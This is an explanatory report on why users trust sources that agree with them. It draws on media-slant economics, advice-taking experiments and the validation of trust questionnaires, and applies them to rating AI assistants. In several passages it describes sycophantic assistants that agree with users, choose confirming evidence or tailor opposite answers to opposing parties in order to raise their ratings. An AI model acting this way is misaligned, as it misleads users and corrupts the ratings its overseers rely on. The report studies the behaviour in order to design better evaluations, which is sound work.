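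The slant lowers the firm's overall accuracy only from 80 to 78 per cent, but it lowers accuracy from 80 to 63 per cent when readers are wrong and need correcting. The firm slants its reports because readers take agreement as a sign of quality. With the slant, both kinds of firm agree with readers 70 per cent of the time, so readers who understand the incentive no longer learn anything about quality from agreement.

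Independent evidence about the truth weakens the incentive to slant reports, because a firm that misreports may be found out. In the model, slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and above a certain point the firm reports honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite weather forecasting, where feedback is almost immediate. When forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. They also analysed the American football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000. After adjusting for the betting odds, they found that the editors picked one New York team more often than average and the other less often, with no general favouritism towards local teams. Both results fit the model, though forecasters and sports editors differ from political reporters in many ways besides feedback.

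Something similar can happen with an AI model even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Training it on user ratings rewards whatever raises them, including agreement if users reasonably take agreement as a sign of quality. Feedback also varies greatly between uses. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, but someone who asks whether to forgive her sister may never find out whether the advice was good. There is therefore more reason to suspect that agreement has raised ratings of personal advice than ratings of code.

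Newspapers face a restraint on slanting that assistants largely lack. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a firm with equal numbers of readers on each side will report honestly, because slanting would lose it as much with one half as it gained with the other. This works because everyone reads the same report. An assistant writes a separate reply for each user, so it can tell a tenant that the deposit is his and tell the landlord the opposite.

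### Small biases and large differences in trust

Agreement can mislead people whose own reasoning is slightly biased, even if no source tailors its answers to anyone. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who consider a long series of political questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. These people never learn the true answers, so they judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they believe is noisy but unbiased.

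People whose own reasoning is unbiased learn exactly how accurate each source is by comparing its answers with theirs over many questions. Their random errors average out, even if they are poor judges of any single question. This is the best case for letting agreement count. Gentzkow and colleagues also show that people who have no standard they trust can never learn which sources are reliable, so telling users to ignore their own judgement would leave them with no basis for assessing a source.

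A small bias changes the result a lot. In the simplest version of the model, a person's long-run trust in a source is:

trust = α + bβ/a

Here α is the source's true accuracy and β is its political slant, while *a* is the accuracy of the person's own reasoning and *b* is its bias. All four are correlations, so an accuracy of 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless.

Suppose a person has weak reasoning (a = 0.2) and a small conservative bias (b = 0.1). Their trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.6, which matches its accuracy. Their trust in a conservative source with an accuracy of only 0.4 and a slant of 0.6 is 0.4 + 0.06/0.2 = 0.7, so they trust the less accurate source more. Someone with the same reasoning ability and an equal liberal bias has a trust of only 0.1 in that conservative source.

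The gap comes from dividing by *a*. A person who knows that his reasoning is weak expects even a perfect source to match it only loosely, so he takes a slightly better match as strong evidence that a source is reliable. The correlation between his reasoning and the source's reports is 0.14 for the slanted source and 0.12 for the neutral one. He divides both by 0.2, which turns a difference of 0.02 into one of 0.1. If his reasoning were much better (*a* = 0.8) but equally biased, he would rate the slanted source at about 0.48, close to the correct value of 0.4.

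Being humble about one's own judgement therefore doesn't help, because in this model people who know their reasoning is weak treat agreement as the strongest evidence that a source is reliable. Hearing from sources on both sides doesn't reliably help either. Collecting more user ratings removes noise but not a bias that many raters share. If a thousand tenants all slightly overestimate their rights, they will consistently give the highest marks to assistants that also overestimate those rights.

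### Judging a study by its conclusion

Experts also rate evidence by whether it agrees with them. In 1993, J. J. Koehler published a study of how scientists evaluate research on extrasensory perception (ESP). According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38 per cent of the parapsychologists and 30 per cent of the sceptics replied. Each respondent evaluated an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied both the quality of its methods (such as randomisation and whether the judges were blind) and whether it found evidence of ESP.

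Sceptics and parapsychologists both gave better ratings to experiments that supported what they already believed. The sceptics did so slightly more, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p < 0.10).

Gentzkow and Shapiro cite this as the pattern that Bayesian reasoning would produce, and they are right up to a point. If telepathy doesn't exist, an experiment that detects it must be flawed. But the scientists could read a description of the methods, and the more of a study's quality a reader can check directly, the less its conclusion should affect his rating. And as the two groups held opposite views on whether ESP exists, one group was giving higher ratings to studies that agreed with its mistaken belief. Each scientist may have reasoned well from his own beliefs, but someone who collected their ratings would have learned as much about the raters as about the study.

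The same pattern could also arise because people want to be right. Koehler's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. However, in *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) found politically motivated judgements of sources in an experiment where a Bayesian would learn nothing about the sources.

### Evidence that agrees with the user

An assistant can also agree with a user through the evidence it selects, without saying that she is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models this mathematically. In the model, a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the world, which would gradually lead a rational user to the truth. A sycophantic one replies with examples of what she would see if her hypothesis were true, and she mistakes them for independent evidence.

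Batista and Griffiths prove that such a conversation brings users no closer to the truth on average. Each user picks a hypothesis with a probability that matches her degree of belief in it, and the chatbot draws its example from that hypothesis. Averaged over users, the examples therefore appear exactly as often as the users' existing beliefs predict, so the average belief does not change. But an individual user keeps seeing examples that fit the hypothesis she named, and becomes more and more sure of it.

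Their experiment with number sequences tested this prediction. The rule behind 2-4-6 was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis about the rule and how confident they were in it. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
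|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, no instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbots that had instructions about sequences gave only ones that obeyed the true rule, so the one that confirmed people's guesses misled them without giving any false examples. A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants but could choose any sequences. With it, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule, somewhat more than with the default. Flattery seems to have mattered less here than the choice of examples. The comparison between random sequences and the default was exploratory, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the group whose guesses were confirmed). But the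 difference in how many people found the rule is large and in the direction the model predicts.

This matters for ratings because a user who becomes more confident in his own judgment will treat the next agreement as stronger evidence that the source is reliable. If the tenant's estimate of his own accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent, each agreement will multiply his odds that he has the good source by 1.46 instead of 1.32, even though he has learned nothing more about leases.

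### What to remove and what to keep

The argument for counting agreement as a sign of reliability applies to a user who has no better evidence, but not to an evaluator who knows the correct answers. On a yes/no question, a correct answer agrees with a user who is right and disagrees with one who is wrong, so once the evaluator has marked the answer, whether it agreed adds no information about the source. If two assistants both answer correctly and differ only in that one had to contradict its user, any extra trust users place in one over the other is unearned.

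Where there is no answer key, as in most personal disputes, agreement may be some of the best evidence available. An evaluator should give it more weight when the user knows the subject and the assistant could not have known the user's opinion. Removing agreement from the ratings altogether would discard this evidence. It would also penalize the good source for agreeing with the tenant 18 percentage points more often than the mediocre one, when it did so because it was right more often. A statistical adjustment that controls for agreement but not accuracy has the same problem.

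Credit for agreeing is unearned, then, if the assistant would have gained it whether or not the user was right. This includes all the credit for endorsing mistakes, and some of the credit for endorsing sound claims if the assistant would have endorsed them even if they were wrong. When a sycophant agrees with a tenant who is right, its answer deserves a high quality rating because it is correct, but the sycophant doesn't deserve more trust on the next question.

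Scoring answers for accuracy doesn't remove all of this credit, because the sycophant in the example gets 77 per cent by copying a user who is usually right. Giving equal weight to the questions the user gets right and those the user gets wrong removes the rest. The good source still scores 90 per cent and the mediocre one 60, but the sycophant scores 95 per cent on the questions the user gets right and 5 per cent on the others, an average of 50, the same as tossing a coin.

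## How people judge advisers and sources

Balancing the questions in this way requires an evaluator who knows the answers. Users usually don't, but they still have to decide how far to trust an assistant. Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying how people decide whom to trust. Some study when people take or ignore advice, and others study what makes a speaker credible. Both kinds of research suggest that people trust those who agree with them more than they should, and that showing people who was right helps correct this.

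### Measuring trust by how far people move

Many researchers don't ask people whether they trust an adviser, and look instead at what they do with the advice. In the standard judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is how far the judge moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

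weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the tenant wants to know how long a court would take to decide his claim. He guesses 10 weeks, the assistant says 30, and he settles on 15. The weight is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25, so he moved a quarter of the way to the assistant's estimate. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it.

If the assistant had also said 10 weeks, the formula would give 0/0, which is undefined, however much he trusted the assistant. In Haran and Weisel's *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), only 0.2 per cent of participants' first answers matched the advice exactly when they estimated averages. When they judged which of two colours filled more of a grid, 57.5 per cent of first answers matched, and the researchers had to leave those cases out when they counted changes of mind. An assistant that agreed with users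 95 per cent of the time, like the sycophant in the earlier example, would leave one case in twenty to analyse.

Researchers can recover most of these cases by asking people how sure they are before and after the advice. But agreement and disagreement are hard to compare, because a judge who is 90 per cent sure can gain only ten points when the adviser agrees but can lose many more when the adviser disagrees. In a lab experiment reported in Jaquiery's thesis chapter, *Psychology of advisor choice*, disagreement changed people's confidence about twice as much as agreement did. The gap narrowed when he adjusted for how far their confidence could rise or fall.

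The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the first answer. If the assistant says 12 weeks and the tenant moves from 10 to 12, the weight is 1. If it says 30 and he moves by the same two weeks, the weight is 0.1. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, note that people also tend to discount advice more the further it is from their own opinion. An assistant that stays close to what users already think can get a high weight of advice while barely changing their answers, so agreement still affects measures of trust based on behaviour.

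Jaquiery solved this by having two advisers occasionally give the same kind of advice. People estimated the years of historical events with help from one adviser whose answers were usually close to the truth and another whose answers were usually close to their own. On two or three questions, each adviser instead gave an answer about as far from the truth as the participant's, but on the other side. Someone who dated the first four-minute mile to 1960, when the right answer is 1954, would see an answer around 1948. On these questions, people gave the accurate adviser a weight of 0.62 and the agreeing one 0.50. The difference came from participants who saw the correct answers as they went along. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an answer 12 years from the participant's own is normal from the accurate adviser but surprising from the agreeing one.

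People may also follow advice for reasons other than its quality. Haran and Weisel paired each participant with an adviser who had earlier chosen to give them either ten points, worth money, or only one. The points tripled when transferred and the participant could later return some, so giving all ten showed trust. In the colour task, participants switched to the adviser's answer in 62.5 per cent of disagreements if the adviser had trusted them, compared with 37.6 per cent if the adviser had not. In the averages task, they also gave more weight to advice from a trusting adviser. Yet they credited both kinds of adviser with about the same number of accurate answers (5.0 and 4.7 out of 8, not a significant difference).

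A later study in the same paper found that people also judged a trusting colleague more competent, so a wish to return the favour probably doesn't fully explain the result. But a user might similarly follow an assistant that has been nice to him without thinking it more accurate.

### Varying accuracy and agreement separately

Pescetelli and Yeung studied how people judge advisers when nobody tells them the right answers. They proposed that people track how often an adviser agrees with them, giving more weight to cases where they felt sure of their own answer, and called this *agreement in confidence*. If someone is sure of her answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but if she is guessing, she learns little from the disagreement. This is the same reasoning as in the earlier discussion of yes/no questions, except that the user's chance of being right now varies from one question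 to the next.

In their experiments, participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and chose the one with more dots. They then heard from one of four simulated advisers and answered again. A program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time. Half the participants got feedback, a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

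In the first experiment, the advisers' answers did not depend on the participants' answers. The 46 participants rated advisers who were right 80 per cent of the time as more competent than those who were right 60 per cent of the time, and the more accurate advisers influenced them more. Feedback made no detectable difference, though among participants who received none, the difference in ratings alone was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

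The second experiment, also with 46 people, had a crossed design, meaning that the researchers varied accuracy and agreement independently. They did this by setting how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. For every ten questions, the targets were:

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right (of 7) | Agrees when participant is wrong (of 3) | Accuracy | Agreement |
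|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeing | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The two accurate advisers each get two in every ten answers wrong, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. The agreeing adviser errs mostly by endorsing the participant's wrong answers, and the disagreeing one errs mostly by contradicting right ones.

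The table below gives the size of each effect as generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that goes with each factor:

| | Effect of accuracy | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rated competence, with feedback | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Rated competence, without feedback | Not significant | 0.18 |
| Influence on answers, with feedback | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Influence on answers, without feedback | 0.02 | 0.06 |

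Without feedback, people rated agreeing advisers as more competent and did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but people still rated an agreeing adviser higher than an equally accurate one who disagreed more. Feedback clearly increased the effect of accuracy on the ratings, but it may not have reduced the effect of agreement. The effect of agreement did not differ significantly between the two groups, though with only 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

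Pescetelli and Yeung think the remaining preference shows that people value agreement for its own sake. But their competence score combined ratings of accuracy, trustworthiness and influence with a rating of likeability. Some of the agreement effect may therefore reflect how much people liked the advisers, although agreeing advisers also had slightly more influence on people's answers.

Advisers who usually agreed with participants had more influence even when they disagreed, so participants had formed an opinion of the adviser and weren't just discounting each piece of advice that contradicted them. The trust a sycophantic assistant gains by agreeing could therefore make users more likely to accept its rare corrections, but also any bad advice it gives on questions where they have no opinion.

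The third experiment tested the role of confidence with three advisers who had the same accuracy (70 per cent) and overall rate of agreement (58 per cent). One agreed more often when the participant was right and sure of it (80 per cent) than when right but unsure (60 per cent). Another did the reverse, and the third agreed 70 per cent of the time in both cases. Without feedback, people rated the adviser who agreed with their confident answers highest, though the difference was significant only in comparison with the adviser whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. With feedback, they preferred the adviser who agreed when they were unsure, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.07). An adviser who confirms what someone is already sure of adds little, and people seem to notice this once they get feedback.

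### Choosing whom to ask

People also choose which adviser to consult, much as they choose which assistant to open. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), Jaquiery and Yeung had 360 people get to know two simulated advisers and then choose between them repeatedly. Some did the dots task, while others answered questions about the dates of historical events, with or without feedback while learning about the advisers.

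The table shows the average share of choices that went to the adviser named in each row. The last row gives the figures from Jaquiery's thesis chapter.

| Adviser chosen | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, over less accurate | 57% | 45% (n.s.) | 67% |
| More agreeing, over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (n.s.) |
| Accurate, over agreeing | 54% (n.s.) | 49% (n.s.) | 81% |

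(n.s. = not significantly different from 50 per cent)

Without feedback, people could tell which adviser was more accurate in the dots task but not in the dates task. This is unsurprising given the formula for agreement. People got only 59 per cent of the dates right, so an adviser with 80 per cent accuracy would agree with them on about 55 per cent of questions, and one with 59 per cent accuracy on about 52 per cent. With 15 questions per adviser, the expected difference is about half a question. In the dots task, people were right 71 per cent of the time and had 60 questions with each adviser, so the expected difference is about five questions. People who know little about a subject can't judge advisers by agreement after only a few questions, even if they reason perfectly.

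Jaquiery expected people who received no feedback to prefer an agreeing adviser to an accurate one. On average they had no preference, but in the dots task about half the participants had a preference too strong to put down to chance, and these participants divided almost evenly between the two advisers. A mean trust rating could hide the same kind of split, with some users rating an assistant higher for agreeing with them and others rating it higher for correcting them.

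Choosing the agreeing adviser meant getting less helpful advice. In the dots task, participants' final answers were right five percentage points more often than their first answers when they had the accurate adviser, but one percentage point less often when they had the agreeing one. In the dates task, the accurate adviser reduced people's average error by 9.7 years and the agreeing one by 1.5.

With feedback, 81 per cent of choices went to the accurate adviser, the most encouraging result in the table. But in the dates experiments each adviser always appeared in the same place on the screen, and people tend to pick whichever is at the top. (In two of the dots experiments, where positions were random, they did so about 65 per cent of the time.) Position can't easily explain the rise from 49 per cent without feedback to 81 per cent with it, because the advisers' positions were the same in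 both cases. It is a bigger problem for the finding that 63 per cent of choices in the dates task went to the more agreeing adviser. The equivalent figure in the dots task, 61 per cent, doesn't have this problem.

Jaquiery also tested twice whether people prefer an adviser who agrees with their confident answers. In the lab, 24 people chose that adviser 55 per cent of the time, which is not significantly more than half. That adviser had no more influence on their answers than the other, so the earlier finding did not replicate. In an online version with a stronger contrast between the advisers, 50 people chose that adviser 47 per cent of the time. The evidence that people use agreement to judge advisers is fairly good, but the evidence that they give it more weight when they are confident is mixed.

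### Advisers who confirm what clients already know

An adviser can use early agreement to win trust and rely on that trust later. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, tested this with 1,274 Australian adults, who watched videos of actors playing financial advisers. Each participant saw the same two advisers discuss four topics, with one giving good advice and the other bad advice on each, and chose which to follow.

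Two of the topics, paying off credit card debt and merging retirement accounts, were easy. The other two, comparing index fund fees and spreading money across different shares, were hard. Participants followed the good advice 83 per cent of the time overall and more than 90 per cent on debt. Afterwards they compared the two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities.

One study included two advisers who each gave good advice on two topics and bad advice on two. One was right about the easy topics, which came first and last, and wrong about the hard ones in between. Participants rated this adviser about as trustworthy and competent as one who was right about everything. The other was right about the hard topics and wrong about the easy ones, and participants trusted this adviser less than any except those who were always wrong. This second adviser is arguably more useful to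 a client, having given good advice where the client needed help.

Agnew and colleagues explain the result with a model by Fryer, Harms and Jackson. In the model, people must interpret each piece of evidence as it arrives, and they take unclear evidence as support for what they already believe. A client who hears sensible advice about debt forms a good opinion of the adviser. He can't tell whether the next piece of advice, about fund fees, is good, so he assumes it is and trusts the adviser more.

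A simpler explanation is that people marked advisers down only for mistakes they could see. But the order of topics did seem to matter, since people who heard clearly bad advice first gave lower ratings than people who heard clearly good advice first, even though the two groups otherwise received similar information. Under either explanation, the ratings mostly reflect how the adviser did on questions the client could already answer.

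The clients came to trust the adviser because they recognised that the advice about debt was right. Their mistake was extending that trust to subjects on which they had no evidence about the adviser. A user could make the same mistake by testing an assistant on a few questions he already knows the answers to and then trusting its answer about clause 14, even if the assistant never flattered him.

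Real clients don't seem to do much better. Agnew and colleagues cite a field study by the Australian financial regulator in which more than 80 per cent of consumers who visited an adviser said they trusted that adviser. By objective ratings, only 5 per cent had received good advice.

### When the adviser is an AI model

The simulated advisers in these experiments mostly appeared as people or neutral avatars, and users might judge software differently. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested agreement in confidence with a machine learning model as the adviser. Participants read about real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and made a final one.

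The first 20 cases were ones that people tend to answer confidently, according to an earlier pilot study. The model gave the majority's answer in 40, 70 or 100 per cent of them, depending on the group. Lu and Yin then measured how willing participants were to follow the model in ten more cases. When participants knew nothing about the model's accuracy, how often it had agreed with them significantly affected how much they relied on it.

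In a second experiment, participants learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50 or 80 per cent, before the last ten. Their reliance on the model then depended mainly on that figure and no longer on agreement. This effect was stronger than the one Pescetelli and Yeung found with feedback after every answer. A single percentage may be easier to use than a running impression of hundreds of answers, but the tasks and measures differed too much for a direct comparison.

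Lu and Yin think that relying on a model's overall accuracy also has a disadvantage. Two models with the same overall accuracy may get different cases right, and a user who looks only at the percentage could miss useful evidence in where each model agrees and disagrees with him.

Their third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. When people disagreed with the model on questions they were sure about, they relied on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other questions they were sure about. The disagreement had no effect if they had mostly agreed with it when they were unsure. Under the simple version of agreement in confidence, people would lose trust in both cases, so they must use confidence in a more complicated way, with AI advisers as with simulated human ones.

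Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. This may be partly reasonable, since a trained clinician's judgement is evidence about whether the system is right. But if psychologists follow the system only when it agrees with them, it can't correct their mistakes.

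### Expertise, honesty and bias

To explain why people believe some speakers and not others, persuasion researchers traditionally divide credibility into expertise, which is whether the speaker knows the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker will tell it. This report uses "trustworthiness" more broadly, to cover reliability as well as honesty.

Wallace, Wegener and Petty argued in 2020 that this division leaves out bias. Their paper, *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, treats dishonesty as a willingness to mislead and bias as a slanted view of the matter. A mother who says her son is the best pianist in his year may be sincere, and may even be a piano teacher, but few people would take her word for it. The researchers found that people distinguish bias from dishonesty. Seeing a source as biased lowered its credibility even after they controlled for how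 honest, expert and likeable it seemed.

The distinction matters for assistants because one can be sycophantic without saying anything false, by choosing which true facts to mention, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. If asked whether such an assistant was honest, a user could correctly say yes. Asking whether it was biased may not help much either, because people find it hard to notice a slant towards their own side, as in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

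People are better at spotting bias when they know what a speaker has to gain. In a 1978 study, *Causal inferences about communicators and their effect on opinion change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken gave students a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some students learned that the politician had a pro-business background or was addressing supporters of the company. They thought him less biased and found the speech more persuasive than students who learned that he was an environmentalist addressing environmentalists. When a speaker argues against the position people expect, bias doesn't explain the argument, and the most obvious remaining explanation is that the facts support it.

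Eagly and colleagues also separated two reasons for expecting a slanted message. A speaker with *knowledge bias* has a one-sided view of the facts, perhaps because of his background. A speaker with *reporting bias* adjusts what he says to please the audience, so sycophancy is a form of reporting bias. For an assistant, the distinction is close to the difference between misreading clause 14 for everybody and misreading it only for tenants.

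Their result suggests that an assistant should gain credibility when it tells a user something unwelcome. Yet in the Reddit experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people put less trust in the reply that faulted them. The two findings are compatible, because the students heard a speaker argue against the position they expected him to take, whereas the Reddit participants read a reply that went against their own position. A user will find an assistant more credible for disagreeing only if he expected it to agree, and people who don't notice flattery have no reason to expect agreement. The tenant might believe B more readily if he knew that most assistants would have taken his side.

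Agreement on one subject can also raise trust on another. In *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks, Copland and colleagues asked people to sort coloured shapes into two categories. The researchers led participants to look for a rule, but assigned the categories at random. Participants could learn how often several other players were right and how far those players shared their politics. They preferred to ask politically like-minded players about the shapes, even when others had been more accurate. They also gave the like-minded players' answers more weight and overestimated how good those players were at the task.

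The argument for treating agreement as evidence hardly applies here, because a shared view on immigration is almost no evidence of good judgment about shapes. A more likely explanation is the *halo effect*, in which a general liking for someone raises ratings of their separate qualities. If assistants produce the same effect, one that endorses a user's politics in one conversation could get a better score for its tax advice in a later one. An analyst could not trace that score to the earlier conversation if the ratings dataset stored each conversation separately.

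### Collecting better ratings of assistants

The most useful change is to show raters how accurate an assistant has been before they rate it. Feedback increased the effect of accuracy on ratings in Pescetelli and Yeung's study, on choices between more and less accurate advisers in Jaquiery and Yeung's, and on reliance on an AI model in Lu and Yin's. A developer could have raters answer questions with known answers, show them each assistant's answer and then the correct one, and then ask how much they trust each assistant.

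Raters may simply repeat the feedback they receive. If an evaluator tells them that an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and they rate it four out of five, their ratings add no information. The dates experiments offer a partial solution, because participants got feedback while learning about the advisers but not while choosing between them. Raters could similarly learn about an assistant on questions with known answers and then rate it on new ones. The first set should include hard questions, because Agnew and colleagues' participants formed their opinions mainly from the easy ones. This approach doesn't work for personal disputes that have no correct answer, where some of the largest agreement effects have appeared.

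Evaluators should also ask about bias separately from honesty. "Did the assistant tell you anything untrue?" and "Did it leave out anything that the other side would have mentioned?" can have different answers for the same conversation. A good question about bias for the tenant would be whether he thinks the landlord would have got the same reply. It makes him consider a reader who wants the opposite answer, so he doesn't have to detect a slant in his own favour directly. Researchers would need to give the assistant the landlord's version to test whether people can answer such a question accurately.

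A third measure is how much users trust an assistant after it has disagreed with them and turned out to be right. An evaluator could randomly assign people to an assistant that correctly contradicts them or one that correctly confirms their answer, show both groups the proof, then compare their trust on the next question. To keep the weight of advice comparable, the assistants' next answers should be equally far from the users' own. Since both assistants would have been equally accurate, any extra trust in the one that agreed would be an effect of agreement.

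The research supports conflicting predictions about the result. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants rated agreeing advisers higher even when participants could see who was right, which suggests that the correction would earn the assistant less trust. But the less agreeable adviser in their study also contradicted participants more often when the participants were right, and they may have resented that. If people judge an assistant the way Eagly and colleagues' students judged the politician, the correction could earn it more trust, especially from users who had expected flattery.

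## What trust questionnaires measure

Most of these designs end with a user filling in a trust scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI rely on questionnaires. Researchers need evidence that the resulting score reflects trust and not, for instance, how pleased the user was that the assistant agreed with him.

### How researchers validate a scale

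Collecting that evidence is called validation. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) went through most of the usual steps to measure how far users feel that an AI system shares their values. They wrote a definition, collected 1,429 questions from existing questionnaires, reworded them and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated how relevant each question was to the definition, which left 106. About 600 people then watched or read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a travel agent, and answered all 106.

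The next step was *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Researchers assume that the questions in a group share an underlying cause, called a factor. The analysis produced two groups, one about whether the system understands the user and one about whether its actions fit what the user wants. Hegemann and colleagues kept the 15 questions that belonged most clearly to one group or the other. They tested the grouping on a new sample of about 260 people and dropped two more questions. They also checked whether the scores related to other measures as expected.

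Many studies stop much earlier and report only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of *internal consistency*, meaning how strongly the items in a scale correlate with one another. In its simplest form:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Suppose a 12-item scale has six questions about trust and six about the weather, and items correlate at 0.6 within each half and at zero across the halves. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.27, so alpha is 0.82, which most researchers would call good.

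A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a scale measures one thing, let alone trust. Six rewordings of "I enjoyed being agreed with" would also have a high alpha. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) supports its five-item trust rating with alpha and a factor analysis in which all five items reflected a common factor. The factor analysis is better evidence that the items measure one thing, but that thing could still be a general liking for the answer.

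Alpha also doesn't show whether different people give the same ratings. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two people rate, from 1 to 5, how trustworthy 180 AI-written texts would seem to an average reader. The two raters gave the same rating to only 46 per cent of the texts. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.39. At that level, a researcher would have to average ratings from about seven people per text to reach a reliability of 0.8.

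The two raters' scores differed partly because one was more generous (averaging 3.53 against 2.75), but they also ranked the texts rather differently. Comparisons were much more consistent. When two annotators chose the more trustworthy text in each of 200 pairs, they made the same choice 87 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because each task had only two people. Consistency also doesn't make raters right, since two people who favour claims they already believe may agree closely.

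### How agreement gets into a trust score

Trust ratings can reflect a user's general approval of an assistant because of the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. A user who is pleased with an assistant may rate it highly for competence, honesty and consistency without having considered any of them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), ratings of trust and overall quality correlated at 0.89, about as high as the two scales' reliability allows.

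Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, showed 44 people two conversations in which a lonely user asked a chatbot for advice. ChatGPT had written one chatbot's replies to inspire emotional trust and the other's to lack it. The first chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale of emotional trust, as intended, and 0.80 points higher on a scale of *cognitive trust*, which covers qualities such as competence and reliability. Some of the gain in cognitive trust may be deserved, because empathy is part of advising a lonely user well. But the cognitive scale also covers consistency and predictability, which have little to do with warmth, so the chatbot's warmth may have raised its cognitive score by more than it deserved.

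Correlations also rise when one person gives all the answers in one sitting. The tenant's mood and the way he uses rating scales affect all his answers, so his trust and agreement scores will move together even if he doesn't connect the two. Psychologists call this *shared-method bias* or common method bias. *Common Method Bias*, a review by Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), describes it in its full title as widespread and not easy to fix. One partial remedy is to have someone else read the conversation and record whether the assistant agreed with the user. Another is to measure trust in a second way, such as by whether users later rely on the assistant. If users' trust ratings correlate more strongly with their own agreement ratings than with their reliance, shared-method bias is a likely reason.

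Some people also tend to say yes to any statement on a questionnaire. If "I trust this assistant" and "This assistant shared my view" are both statements to accept or reject, these people will raise the correlation between trust and agreement. Shang and colleagues used pairs of opposite adjectives instead, such as "incompetent–competent", partly because this format has no statement to say yes to.

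The most avoidable problem is a questionnaire item that mentions agreement. In *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025), participants rated their rapport with a chatbot called Holly, including whether she "was supportive of my ideas". They also rated how similar Holly was to them, as part of a likeability scale. These items are reasonable for measuring rapport and liking, but an evaluator who averaged them with the questionnaire's items on competence and knowledge would give Holly a higher score for agreeing, even if users judged her trustworthiness completely separately from whether she agreed with them.

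### Trust and distrust

The most widely used trust scale in AI research dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote it for automation in general. It has seven items about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five about distrust. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between the two sets and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse-score the distrust answers and average all 12.

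Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice with 1,485 people, who each watched one video of an AI system performing well and one of a system failing. A self-driving car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

A single-factor model fitted the answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.887 against the researchers' target of at least 0.95. Separating trust from distrust raised the index to 0.952, but the RMSEA, another measure of fit, was 0.103, still above the target of less than 0.06. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 and were related differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than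 with trust (−0.32).

Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores without reversing any items. They acknowledge that the two factors might partly reflect wording, since people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. A habit of agreeing with statements also affects separate scores more than a combined one. Someone who adds a point to every answer out of habit raises both separate scores by a full point, but would raise the combined score by only a sixth of a point, because the five reversed items would cancel most of the increase.

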